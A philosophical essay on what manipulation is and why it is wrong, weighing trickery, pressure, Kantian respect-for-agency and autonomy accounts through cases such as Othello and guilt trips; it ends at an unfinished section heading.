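# Why manipulation is wrong

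## What is manipulation, and what must an explanation of its wrongness explain?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or choose without relying on reasoning or force. Parents, children, advertisers, doctors, politicians and lovers all do it. The word comes from the Latin for "hand", and an orthopaedist can still manipulate a fracture. The psychological sense is newer, and *An Elusive Concept*, by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025), dates its first recorded use in English to 1828. Philosophers published the first papers on the meaning of manipulation in the 1970s and few more until the 2000s, when a debate about nudges (deliberate changes in the presentation of options that steer a choice without removing options or adding significant costs) drew more of them to the subject. People who call someone manipulative are usually condemning her, but philosophers disagree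 about what she has done wrong.

### Between persuasion and coercion

*Manipulation* (Todd 2013) gives the example of two men who want Valerie's money. Cody demands her money or her life, while Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Neither man is manipulating her. Cody is attempting coercion, which means influence by force, or by threats that leave the target no acceptable alternative. (The target is the person whose belief, feeling or choice someone tries to influence.) The phrase about acceptable alternatives comes from the philosopher Allen Wood, whose essay on coercion and manipulation Harrison (2015) reviews in *Manipulation*. Rick is attempting rational persuasion by offering Valerie reasons and evidence that she can assess.

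Manipulation covers some of the ways of influencing people that fall between reasoning and force. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Reasoning with her has failed, and he is not prepared to use force. He can still make her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip), nag her until she gives in, or flatter and charm her so that she wants to please him. He can also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting). Noggle lists ten such tactics and concedes that not everyone will count all of them as manipulation. The details also matter. If Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative at all.

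A good deal of ordinary influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, yet nobody would normally call it manipulation. Cohen's examples include smiling at a clerk when you reach his desk and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. Where to draw the line between manipulation and coercion is partly a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, for example, excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation.

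### Attempts at a definition

One family of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine (it almost certainly does not), a hidden message could get viewers to drink a certain cola without considering whether to, which would seem a clear case of manipulation. Cohen, though a critic, grants that the idea covers a surprising range of tactics, from a high asking price that anchors a buyer's offer to flattery that softens an objection. But it covers too much. Todd imagines a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him. He is not inviting her to reflect on whether she should, yet many people would hesitate to say that he is manipulating her.

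Noggle's early work belongs to a family of "trickery" views, which model manipulation on deception. A deceiver gives the target a false belief, and on these views a manipulator gives her a faulty mental state, which may be a belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or a focus on the wrong thing. This distinguishes fair appeals to emotion from manipulative ones. Making someone afraid of a serious danger improves her grasp of her situation, while making her afraid of a trivial one worsens it. But Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband, Mark, who cooks horribly and tells his wife Carola to eat his food or he will hurt himself. Carola need not come to believe or feel anything mistaken, since she just faces a nasty consequence if she doesn't eat.

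Mark better fits the pressure view, on which a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant or tiring without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in a 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a physician lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient turns down a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with his doctor. The pressure view easily accounts for nagging and sulking, and it places manipulation between persuasion and coercion on a single scale of force. It does not account for misdirection, since someone who leaves false evidence for another person to find puts no pressure on anybody. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

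Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition doesn't explain what the two have in common that leads people to use one word for both. Noggle has recently proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Other philosophers focus on the manipulator's state of mind, but disagree about whether she must intend to manipulate.

Still others have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulativeness is associated with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen reaches a similar view after testing the leading definitions on realistic cases and repeatedly finding that one already needs a sense of what manipulation is to apply them. On this view, an act counts as manipulation because it resembles clear cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022),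 in *Online manipulation*, leave open whether a definition is possible, but they adapt a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell to point out that geologists study mountains even though nobody has a strict definition of a mountain.

Jongepier and Klenk also argue that if no feature is common to all manipulation, then no single moral reason can count against all of it. They are right, but the wrongful cases might still share a feature that the harmless ones lack, so a philosopher could explain what makes those cases wrong without defining manipulation.

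### Keeping the definition apart from the verdict

Noggle distinguishes the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, if every influence other than persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, then it is wrong to influence a clerk by smiling.

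Most philosophers do not define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that "murder" means wrongful homicide, although doing so would settle both questions at once. Wood gives the best-known argument against such a definition. He wants words such as "manipulation" and "coercion" to pick out objective facts about a situation, so that those facts can serve as reasons for condemning it. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the point with social media. Someone who asks what is wrong with social media learns something when told that it can be manipulative. If "manipulative" simply meant "influencing people wrongfully", the answer would do little more than repeat that something is wrong.

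Wood also argues from the case of a politician who silences a heckler at a rally by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards remove the man. Onlookers might well applaud, but this argument is weaker, since they could be applauding the politician for choosing the lesser of two wrongs. The point about explanation is harder to answer, at least for anyone who wants to know why manipulation is wrong, because a definition that already includes the wrongness doesn't explain it.

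None of this rules out defining manipulation in terms of, say, deception, which most people have separate grounds for thinking bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does roughly this in *Manipulation* (2025). He defines manipulation before he judges it, because it might sometimes be good, for example if a woman manipulates her husband to reduce a serious risk to his health. But he also says that his preferred definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong.

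An act is presumptively wrong (many philosophers write "prima facie wrong") if it is wrong unless something in the situation removes the objection entirely. An act is pro tanto wrong if it has a feature that always counts morally against it, though other considerations may outweigh that feature. An act is wrong all things considered if it is still wrong after we weigh every consideration for and against it.

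Presumptive and pro tanto wrongs differ in whether any objection remains when the act turns out to be permissible. Noggle mentions misdirection in games. If a feint in football is only presumptively wrong, and the rules and spirit of the game remove the objection to it, there is nothing to regret, and nobody thinks the player should have looked for a more candid way past the defender. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, a person with excellent grounds for manipulating someone would still have done better to find an honest method, if one was available. Usage varies, and Todd uses "prima facie wrong" for an act that is permissible only with an excuse or a justification. Which of these labels fits manipulation is disputed.

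### Three test cases

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago pretends to be Othello's loyal friend while plotting to destroy him. He leads Othello to suspect, falsely, that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and arranges for her handkerchief to turn up where it will look like proof. Othello becomes jealous and kills Desdemona, then himself. Iago uses trickery throughout, and never threatens Othello or wears him down.

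The guilt trip is a smaller and more familiar case. A woman has told a friend that she won't help him move house on Saturday because she wants the day to herself. He reminds her of the weekends he gave up for her, says he supposes he will manage alone, and lets her see his disappointment. Everything he says is true, and she knows exactly what he is doing. She goes anyway, because he has made refusing more unpleasant than carrying boxes. Sunstein gives a similar example, in which a father tells an adult child who has not visited that he raised the child for all those years, and asks who knows how much longer he will live. Noggle observes that guilt trips often involve trickery, since they can make the target feel guilt that is excessive or misplaced. But the friend may not be tricking the woman, since she may owe him something and feel about as guilty as she should.

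The remaining case puts Irving and Tonya in different circumstances. Tonya has decided on her own to leave an abusive partner, but now she is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, and she keeps to her decision. This is benevolent manipulation because he is trying to benefit her, and he is protecting a choice she made herself. Noggle does not specify the tactic, but Irving might exaggerate how badly things would go or play on her fear of what her friends would think.

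### What a good explanation has to do

Iago and the friend with the boxes use methods that have little in common. A philosopher who traces the wrong of manipulation to false belief can easily explain what Iago does wrong, but not so obviously what the friend does wrong. One who traces it to the burden of refusing has the opposite problem. Either trickery and pressure share an underlying wrong, or people use "manipulation" for two different wrongs, in which case the philosopher has to explain each of them.

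An explanation must also account for whom the manipulator wrongs. *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (Gibert 2023) separates the bad effects of manipulation from the wrong of manipulating someone, other things being equal. Desdemona's death is reason enough to condemn Iago, but he could have caused it with a dagger. An explanation must also cover what he did to Othello, who made his own choices throughout. Harrison thinks that manipulators differ from impersonal influences in much the way that a threatening stranger differs from a barking dog. Both may drive someone across the road, with the same loss of freedom, but only the stranger can have wronged her. An explanation should therefore make sense of a complaint that the target can address to somebody. This condition is demanding, because an account on which manipulation is wrong only because it makes the world worse, or only because it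 reveals a bad character, needs a further step to explain Othello's grievance.

In other cases, the complaint is weak or absent. Tonya may well thank Irving. Many people will think that he did nothing terrible, but that an honest conversation would have been better if it would have worked. A good explanation should either account for both reactions or give a reason to reject one. The man in cologne raises a different problem. A philosopher can deny that the man is manipulating his date, or accept that he is but deny that it is wrong. Either reply is acceptable as long as the reason for excusing him doesn't also excuse Iago.

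## Is manipulation wrong because it disrespects rational agency?

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect rational agency, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant. On this view, even though Othello made his own choices throughout, he could complain that Iago operated him like a piece of equipment. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) presents the Kantian objection that manipulation and lies deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy.

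### Kant's rule and two ways to read it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells his readers to use humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" he means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination. The rule allows people to use each other as means. Someone who hires a mason to build a wall does this, and neither of them need object. Kant forbids using people *merely* as a means, and philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what "merely" adds.

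Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. Kant remarks that the lender cannot possibly agree to this way of treating him. In the 1980s Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard developed a reading that takes the remark literally. The borrower's plan works only while the lender doesn't know about it, so the lender has no opportunity to agree to it or refuse it. If he knew the truth and handed over the money anyway, he would be making a gift, and the false promise would have had no effect. A threat removes the opportunity too, because the victim knows the plan but her agreement makes no difference to it. Korsgaard concludes that a person can agree to what someone is doing to her only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.

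Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, argues that Kant was concerned with actual consent. On her reading, an agent uses another person merely as a means if she uses him for her own ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine, actual consent to that particular use. She relies partly on Kant's texts, where he introduces the false promise as a case in which actual consent is lacking and applies the same standard to contracts and servants. The rationale for this standard is that people are not things, so nobody may use them at her own discretion.

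For Kleingeld, whether an agent uses someone merely as a means depends on how the agent reasons. She describes Immanuela, a medical researcher who will experiment only on people who consent and who takes proper care to check that they do. An identical twin impersonates one of the subjects and gives consent in her place. Immanuela has acted correctly, although that subject never agreed to anything. Maleficent, another researcher, experiments on people who she believes have not consented. She uses them merely as a means, even though they have in fact given their consent to her twin, who kept the records to herself.

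Claudia Blöser objects that people can consent to being used merely as a means, so actual consent can't be enough. She imagines a genocidal dictator who restricts dangerous experiments to willing subjects because she is confident that enough utilitarians will volunteer. Kleingeld replies that this dictator accepts the restriction because it saves trouble, and so doesn't meet the requirement to treat consent as a matter of principle. This answers Blöser's example, but if the dictator sincerely held the principle, Kleingeld would have to rely on her further point that an act can be wrong even if it doesn't use anyone merely as a means.

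### The friend with the boxes

Iago's manipulation is clearly wrong on both readings, but the guilt trip is a harder case. A woman has refused to help her friend move house, and he gets her to come by reminding her of past favours and letting her see his disappointment.

On the possible-consent reading, the friend hasn't used her merely as a means, because she has the opportunity to agree to what he is doing or refuse it. She knows he is making refusal unpleasant so that she will carry boxes, and her knowing doesn't spoil the plan, since guilt trips often work on people who see through them. She also has some power over it, because she can tell him to stop, or she can stay at home and put up with an awkward week.

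A defender of this reading might answer that power comes in degrees, and that the friend has reduced the woman's power by making it harder to say no. But a friend who offered her £200 for the day would also make it harder to say no, because she would have to give up the £200. The defender needs to explain why disappointment reduces the woman's power when money doesn't, and the idea of possible consent alone doesn't explain this. The defender could instead appeal to the other half of Kant's rule and say that the friend fails to treat the woman as an end. Kleingeld argues that a mine owner who lets chemicals run into a neighbour's well out of indifference violates the rule even though he doesn't use the neighbour. But on this account the guilt trip is ordinary inconsiderateness, and the account doesn't identify a wrong specific to manipulation.

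The actual-consent reading gives a different result. The friend uses the woman as a means of getting the boxes moved, and he does not make this conditional on her consent. If he had, he would have dropped the matter when she said no, or at most asked whether she was sure. Instead, he treated her refusal as an obstacle. She eventually says yes, but Kleingeld would not automatically count that as genuine consent. Kleingeld considers a man who has sex with a woman in the belief that she consents, although her visible discomfort should have told him otherwise. If he pressured her into saying yes, or failed to take her no seriously, he has used her merely as a means even though he believes that she agreed. The friend asks for much less, but he got the woman to agree in the same way.

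This seems closer to what most people think about guilt trips, but much depends on what "genuine" means. If the woman's yes isn't genuine because the friend manipulated her into it, we need to know what is wrong with manipulation before we can apply the rule. Kleingeld avoids this problem. On her view, the friend shows that he isn't making the woman's consent a condition as soon as he starts wearing down her refusal, whether or not her yes is genuine. The wrong then lies in the principle he acts on, which makes it less clear what complaint the target has. Maleficent's subjects, for example, did consent. They have good reason to think badly of her, but it is harder to say what she has taken from them.

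### Reasons as levers

Other Kantians focus less on consent than on the manipulator's method. Thomas Hill, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes Kant's duty of respect to include the idea that we should try to reason with other people rather than influence them by nonrational techniques. Claudia Mills explains how someone can offer reasons and still fail to do this. A manipulator, she writes, is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He looks for reasons that will move the target, and a bad reason may move her more effectively than a good one.

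Mills's account explains why the friend may be manipulating her even though his remarks are true. He is reasoning with her if he mentions his lost weekends because they bear on what she ought to do, but manipulating her if he mentions them because he knows they make her uncomfortable. But Mills also holds that the manipulator presents reasons he knows to be bad as good ones. That fits Iago's use of the handkerchief but not the friend, who may believe, perhaps correctly, that she owes him a Saturday.

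Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, asks what is wrong with manipulating someone when nobody deceives her. Several of his cases don't seem to involve deception, so the wrongness of manipulation seems to need its own explanation. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread, and both statements are true. A man sulks until his friend gives in. B. F. Skinner's students, according to an old story, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was delivering his lecture from the hallway.

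Noggle's answer is an early version of the trickery view. He thinks a manipulator moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. These include having true beliefs and fitting emotions, and wanting most strongly to do whatever one thinks one has most reason to do. People strive to meet these ideals, and a manipulator tries to stop them. For example, Satan tries to make Christ's hunger stronger than his judgement that he should keep fasting. Noggle's account doesn't depend on Kant, but the striving he describes is an exercise of rational agency, so the account partly explains how a manipulator disrespects that agency.

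Noggle's treatment of sulking shows how the account might extend to the friend with the boxes. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns and Hansel chose last time, but he sulks. He is playing on Gretel's sympathy to get her to give his preference more weight than she should. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he prefers. The friend may likewise be trying to get the woman to give his disappointment too much weight. But we know from Hansel and Gretel's agreement how much his preference ought to count this evening, and most guilt trips take place without such an agreement. Noggle admits that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or mere regret. And if the woman feels no guiltier than she should, her friend hasn't moved any lever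 away from its proper setting.

### Renzo's argument

Hill's contrast between reasoning with people and using nonrational techniques on them suggests that a manipulator goes round the target's reason. Sunstein goes further and has the manipulator depriving her of agency. Massimo Renzo, in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), thinks that the manipulator needs her agency and puts it to work. His argument, on Noggle's account of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs roughly as follows:

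1. A person who is deciding what to do is trying to respond to the reasons she has.
2. A manipulator intentionally interferes with this effort so that she falls short. Either she fails to do what she has reason to do, or she does it for the wrong reason.
3. He interferes by exploiting her capacity to act for reasons, which she keeps throughout. Her own deliberation is a working part of his plan.
4. The plan serves an end that he has set.
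5. He therefore turns her capacity to act for reasons against itself and uses it as a means to his end.
6. This capacity is central to what Kant calls humanity, so the manipulator uses her humanity merely as a means, and that is wrong.

*Othello* illustrates the third premise. Iago's plan depends on Othello caring whether his wife is faithful, noticing where the handkerchief has gone and drawing the obvious conclusion. Iago uses Othello's own judgement to ruin him, which helps to explain why Othello has a complaint that he wouldn't have if Iago had simply stabbed Desdemona.

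The third and fourth premises would not condemn anyone by themselves. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station relies on the stranger's capacity to reason for an end of his own, but he wants her to reason well, whereas a manipulator wants his target to fall short of that. So the argument depends heavily on the second premise, which cases of pressure call into question. In an earlier paper, Renzo discusses soldiers who place civilians in front of themselves so that the enemy won't shoot back. They create a new reason not to shoot by changing the enemy's circumstances, and an enemy who holds his fire is responding to that reason exactly as he should. The friend with the boxes has arguably done the same thing. He has made staying at home unpleasant, which is a reason to avoid it, and the woman has weighed that reason sensibly.

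Renzo's best answer is probably the clause about doing something for the wrong reason. If the woman ought to help, she ought to do it because he is her friend or because she is in his debt, but because of him she does it to escape a bad atmosphere. This is plausible for friends but less so for a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since it is hard to say what the right reason for giving in would have been. Noggle raises a more general difficulty for accounts of this kind. Philosophers mean many things by a person's reasons, which may be objective or only those she would recognise, and may concern morality or only her own interests. Until Renzo tells us which of these a manipulator interferes with, we can't be sure which influences his second premise covers. The fourth premise is also questionable when someone manipulates a person for her own good, though Renzo holds that even a helpful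 manipulator is imposing an end on her.

### Does the view forbid appeals to emotion?

Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. If respecting people means addressing only their intellect, then the only decent way to influence anyone is by unemotional argument. Noggle calls this conclusion implausible, and many ordinary cases support him. A film about texting while driving may show a crash in detail to people who already know that texting is dangerous. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how it would feel to be treated that way. Neither is obviously manipulative, although both rely more on feelings than on new information.

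The usual reply, which trickery views already give, is that a fitting emotion improves a person's grasp of her situation. In his 1996 paper, Noggle explains how it does so by borrowing the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that an emotion directs attention to certain facts. The driver who watches the crash film may have known the statistics for years without giving them their proper weight. Renzo can reply in much the same way, since on his account a speaker who helps the audience respond better to their reasons isn't manipulating them.

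This reply lets the crash film count as non-manipulative, but it weakens the explanation. The original test was whether the speaker addresses the listener's reason or her feelings. Now we have to ask whether the feeling fits the facts. Noggle points out that this is close to the question the appeal to reason was supposed to answer, namely which emotional appeals are manipulative. The idea of disrespect can explain why it is bad to induce a misplaced fear, but it does little to identify which fears are misplaced. When a campaigner frightens voters about immigration or climate change, two people who agree entirely about respect may disagree about whether she is manipulating anyone, because they disagree about the danger.

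Milder cases are still awkward for the Kantian. Someone who dresses up to make a good impression at an interview is trying, slightly, to get the interviewer to respond badly to the evidence, since one smart outfit is a poor guide to what he is like from day to day. A Kantian can answer that interviewers know candidates dress up and allow for it, but she may need a different answer for soothing a nervous guest, which Cohen counts as harmless manipulation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. If he is right to apply the word so widely, the Kantian explanation can cover at most some cases of manipulation.

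### Manipulation by sound argument

The objection from emotional appeals is that the Kantian view condemns too much. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) suggests that it may also condemn too little. Gorin argues against the common view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, and concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments.

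Gorin accepts that some imaginary manipulators bypass reason completely, such as a dean who has psychologists brainwash a lecturer into working harder. But a candidate who privately doubts the existence of God and quotes Scripture to win religious votes doesn't bypass his audience's reason, because he relies on them to infer that he is one of them. Other manipulators subvert reason by stirring up states of mind that interfere with it, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't require this either. In his example, a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline an expensive treatment tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she declines. Without stirring up any such state of mind, he has exploited a bias she already had and so prevented her reasoning from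 serving her aim of living as long as possible.

A manipulator might still always stop the target's reason from working properly. Gorin replies with the case of Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he carries on. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks for the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has reasoned with Jacques, as Hill wanted, and has not exploited a bias or clouded his judgement. Given what Jacques believes and values, his reasoning has worked as it should.

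One could deny that James manipulates Jacques and say that the wrong lies in trying to bring about his cousin's death for money. But many people will feel that James also worked Jacques like a mechanism, and the Kantian explanation was meant to capture that feeling. A second reply, which Gorin considers, is that reason's function is to put us in touch with the reasons there really are. Jacques was wrong to think that a godless life is not worth living, so James made him fall short after all. Renzo could give this reply. But it oddly implies that whether James manipulated Jacques depends on whether a godless life is worth living. If it isn't, then James improved Jacques's grasp of his situation and did nothing to disrespect his agency.

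Mills could reply that James doesn't care whether his arguments are sound, and would have used bad ones if they had worked better. This seems true of James, and Gorin's own later definition of manipulation, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, is similar. But on this view, a sincere atheist could give Jacques the same arguments, with the same result, without manipulating him. The only difference would be the speaker's attitude, and one may wonder how Jacques's complaint could depend on something that didn't affect his reasoning.

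## Is manipulation wrong because it damages autonomy?

A Kantian who wants to condemn James has to point to his attitude, because James's arguments did not impair Jacques's reasoning. Many people instead locate the wrong in what manipulation does to its target, usually saying that it damages her autonomy, her ability to govern her life by her own values and judgement. Medical ethicists often assume something like this when they hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people assume this explanation even more often than they argue for it. Its critics include Gibert, who rejects it altogether, and Sarah Buss, who published an influential attack on it in 2005.

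### Capacity, exercise and success

Kant used "autonomy" for the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that all rational beings have this capacity equally, so it is hard to see how Iago could have reduced Othello's by manipulating him. Personal autonomy, by contrast, comes in degrees. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, defines it as determining one's conduct by the values one cherishes most. He distinguishes it from rational autonomy, which is acting on what one believes to be the weightiest reasons.

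A philosopher who says that manipulation damages personal autonomy could mean that it damages the target's standing capacity for self-government, her exercise of that capacity in a particular choice, or her success in reaching ends she has set herself. An influence can damage one of these without damaging the others. Suppose that Ana wants to spend some of her savings on preventing malaria. A fundraiser tells her, falsely, that his charity hands out mosquito nets. She compares it with other charities, thinks it over and sends a cheque. The lie hasn't damaged Ana's capacity for self-government, and on the face of it she has exercised that capacity, since she acted on her own values after careful thought. But she hasn't achieved her aim, because the charity doesn't hand out nets.

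Now suppose that the nets are real, and that Ana signs because the fundraiser has flattered her until she stopped comparing charities. She achieves her aim and will judge as well as ever tomorrow, but her judgement had little to do with this gift. A more patient fundraiser might take months to convince her that she is too muddled to handle money. Even if he then spent her money exactly as she would have wished, he would have damaged her standing capacity to judge for herself.

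Everyday manipulation rarely damages a person's ability to run their own life. The woman who was guilt-tripped into spending her Saturday carrying boxes is as capable of running her life as she was before. If the guilt trip was wrong because it damaged her autonomy, the damage must be in the choice she made.

### Raz and the argument from hidden influence

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. According to Burra's *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016), Raz thinks such a life requires three things. The person needs certain mental abilities, such as the ability to plan. She needs an adequate range of options, which a man trapped in a pit lacks because he can decide only trivial things. She also needs independence, which means that nobody is coercing or manipulating her.

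Raz treats manipulation separately from the loss of options because a manipulator can leave all the options in place. He writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Othello well, since he could have gone on trusting Desdemona at any point in the play, but Iago interfered with how he decided. Raz's account also explains why Othello has a complaint against another person. Coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, so for Raz they invade autonomy in a way that natural conditions need not, even if the resulting choice is the same.

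Raz's contrast between options and decisions applies less clearly to pressure. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he wants, she can no longer both follow her own plan and keep her friend, so he has removed an option. The friend with the boxes has also removed an option, that of a free Saturday with no bad feeling. And we need to know what an unperverted decision looks like before we can say that manipulation "perverts" decisions.

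Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave a more specific account in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If self-government involves examining what influences us and deciding whether to go along with it, hidden influence threatens our autonomy. The target can't examine an influence she hasn't noticed, so it shapes her choice without her approval and makes the choice less her own. The argument works well for misdirection and for influences that exploit cognitive biases, such as a doctor's choice to quote a survival rate rather than a death rate.

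The view that manipulation damages autonomy because it is hidden doesn't work for nagging. A parent whose teenager has been asking for a new phone all week knows what is going on. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have tried to defend this view by saying that the manipulator hides his intentions, or at least keeps them deniable. But the teenager intends to get the phone and has said so openly. Being hidden also isn't enough by itself to explain the damage. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, points out that a kind word from a colleague or the temperature of a cafeteria may help to cause a choice. People rarely notice such things, and they don't usually conclude that the choice wasn't theirs.

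If nagging damages autonomy, it more plausibly does so through its effect on the will. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators wear down their targets' resistance to temptation, so that the targets form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Noggle's recent theory similarly holds that pressure works by getting the target to act against her better judgement. A parent who believes that buying his teenager a phone is a bad idea, but buys it anyway on the fourth evening of nagging, is rather like a smoker who lights up while wishing he didn't want to. The parent has failed to govern himself, and the teenager has openly caused that failure. But another parent who is nagged just as much may calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and so act on his own judgement.

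### Buss's attack

Buss argues that when it is wrong to manipulate or deceive people, the wrongness has little to do with the value of autonomy.

The first is that the target still chooses for herself. Manipulators don't usually take the choice away, and most of them rely on the target to make it. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out her reasoning about deception as follows:

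1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent her from making the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Buss's example comes from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer* (1843). Johannes deceives Cordelia about his feelings and plans so that she will fall in love with him, and leaves her once she has. Cordelia could have resisted, but she decided to commit herself to him for reasons that seemed excellent to her. She was wrong about the facts, but most people are wrong about something. Columbus wrongly expected to reach India, and we don't normally conclude that he lacked autonomy. If false beliefs generally leave autonomy intact, it is hard to see why they should damage it when another person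 has caused them.

The second part of Buss's argument is that someone who values governing herself wouldn't refuse to let other people manipulate her. This answers defenders of autonomy who accept that a manipulated choice may still be the target's own, but object that she would never agree to such treatment. Manipulation and deception, Buss writes, are "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love. People who are falling for each other pretend to be less interested than they are, hide their worst habits and wait for the right moment to be charming. Martin and Strudler agree, and think that a suitor who starts by declaring the whole truth about himself will be rejected. Someone who wants to be loved, and who thinks clearly about what that involves, has reason to welcome at least some of this treatment.

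### Is the choice still the target's own?

Martin and Strudler reject Buss's first premise. They imagine scientists who secretly remove a man's brain, keep it alive in a vat and feed it the experience of ordinary life. Each morning the man chooses pancakes. He sees this choice as justified, and on Buss's premise it is autonomous, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's factual error about a choice, the less the choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he was taking a gamble. Cordelia thought she was taking one too, but she was mistaken about what Johannes was doing.

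This is plausible up to a point. Martin and Strudler add that the choice of pancakes would still be less than autonomous if the man had fallen into the vat by accident, so error can damage autonomy even when nobody has done wrong. This isn't a problem for their view, because a falling tree can break someone's leg and it is still wrong to break legs. Their exception for errors that are the target's own fault is harder to defend. Othello demands proof but settles for a handkerchief. If he was careless, the exception seems to imply that Iago damaged his autonomy less than he would have damaged a more careful man's, and that a swindler could do less damage by choosing gullible victims. Martin and Strudler could answer that Iago fitted the false beliefs to Othello's weaknesses, which they think makes matters worse.

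They also argue that Johannes compromises Cordelia's autonomy by betraying her trust. She believes him without checking, and so in effect lets him make part of her decision. This accounts for something about Iago that the depth of Othello's error does not. But people let honest doctors make part of their decisions in the same way, and lose nothing by it. Johannes differs from those doctors because he betrays Cordelia, and one could think betrayal is wrong without mentioning autonomy. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to the nagging teenager, whom nobody is trusting.

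Another option is to count achieving one's ends as part of autonomy. On this view, the liar who stopped Ana from preventing malaria reduced her autonomy, because he made her less able to achieve an end she had set for herself. Buss has no quick answer to this, but the same reasoning would apply to a rival who gets the job Ana wanted. He also stops her from achieving one of her ends, yet he hasn't wronged her.

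Enoch gives what seems to me the most promising materials for a reply, although he is mainly writing about nudges.

He thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so knowing that someone chose for herself doesn't settle how autonomous her choice was. He also separates two values, sovereignty (having the final say) and non-alienation (living by one's deep commitments). A dieter who gives in to a dessert has the final say but acts against a deep commitment. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to his commitment but loses the final say.

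Enoch then describes a man who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to take what is at eye level, so she puts the bacon elsewhere, and he doesn't take it. He could have taken it, and he kept to his commitment, but Enoch still thinks his autonomy falls short. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck rather than through skill. Similarly, the man's choice doesn't fully explain why he kept kosher, since a good explanation also has to mention the owner.

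Enoch believes that manipulation often has the same fault. Ana's flatterer is an example. She chose to give, and the gift fits her values, but her choice isn't the reason it fits them. So Buss can be right that the target makes the choice and still be wrong that her autonomy is undamaged. A difficulty is that a good explanation of Valerie's donation to charity has to mention Rick, who persuaded her with moral reasons. Presumably Rick does no damage because he worked through Valerie's judgement, whereas the flatterer didn't work through Ana's. But then we need to know which influences work through a person's judgement, and Raz left this unclear when he wrote of perverting decisions.

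Even so, Buss's first argument depends on a thin idea of autonomy. Her first premise describes something close to what Darwall calls rational autonomy, and by that standard Othello acts autonomously when he kills his wife. People who think that Iago damaged Othello's autonomy mean that Othello was no longer living by what he cared about most, and the premise doesn't show that they are mistaken.

### Would an autonomous person refuse?

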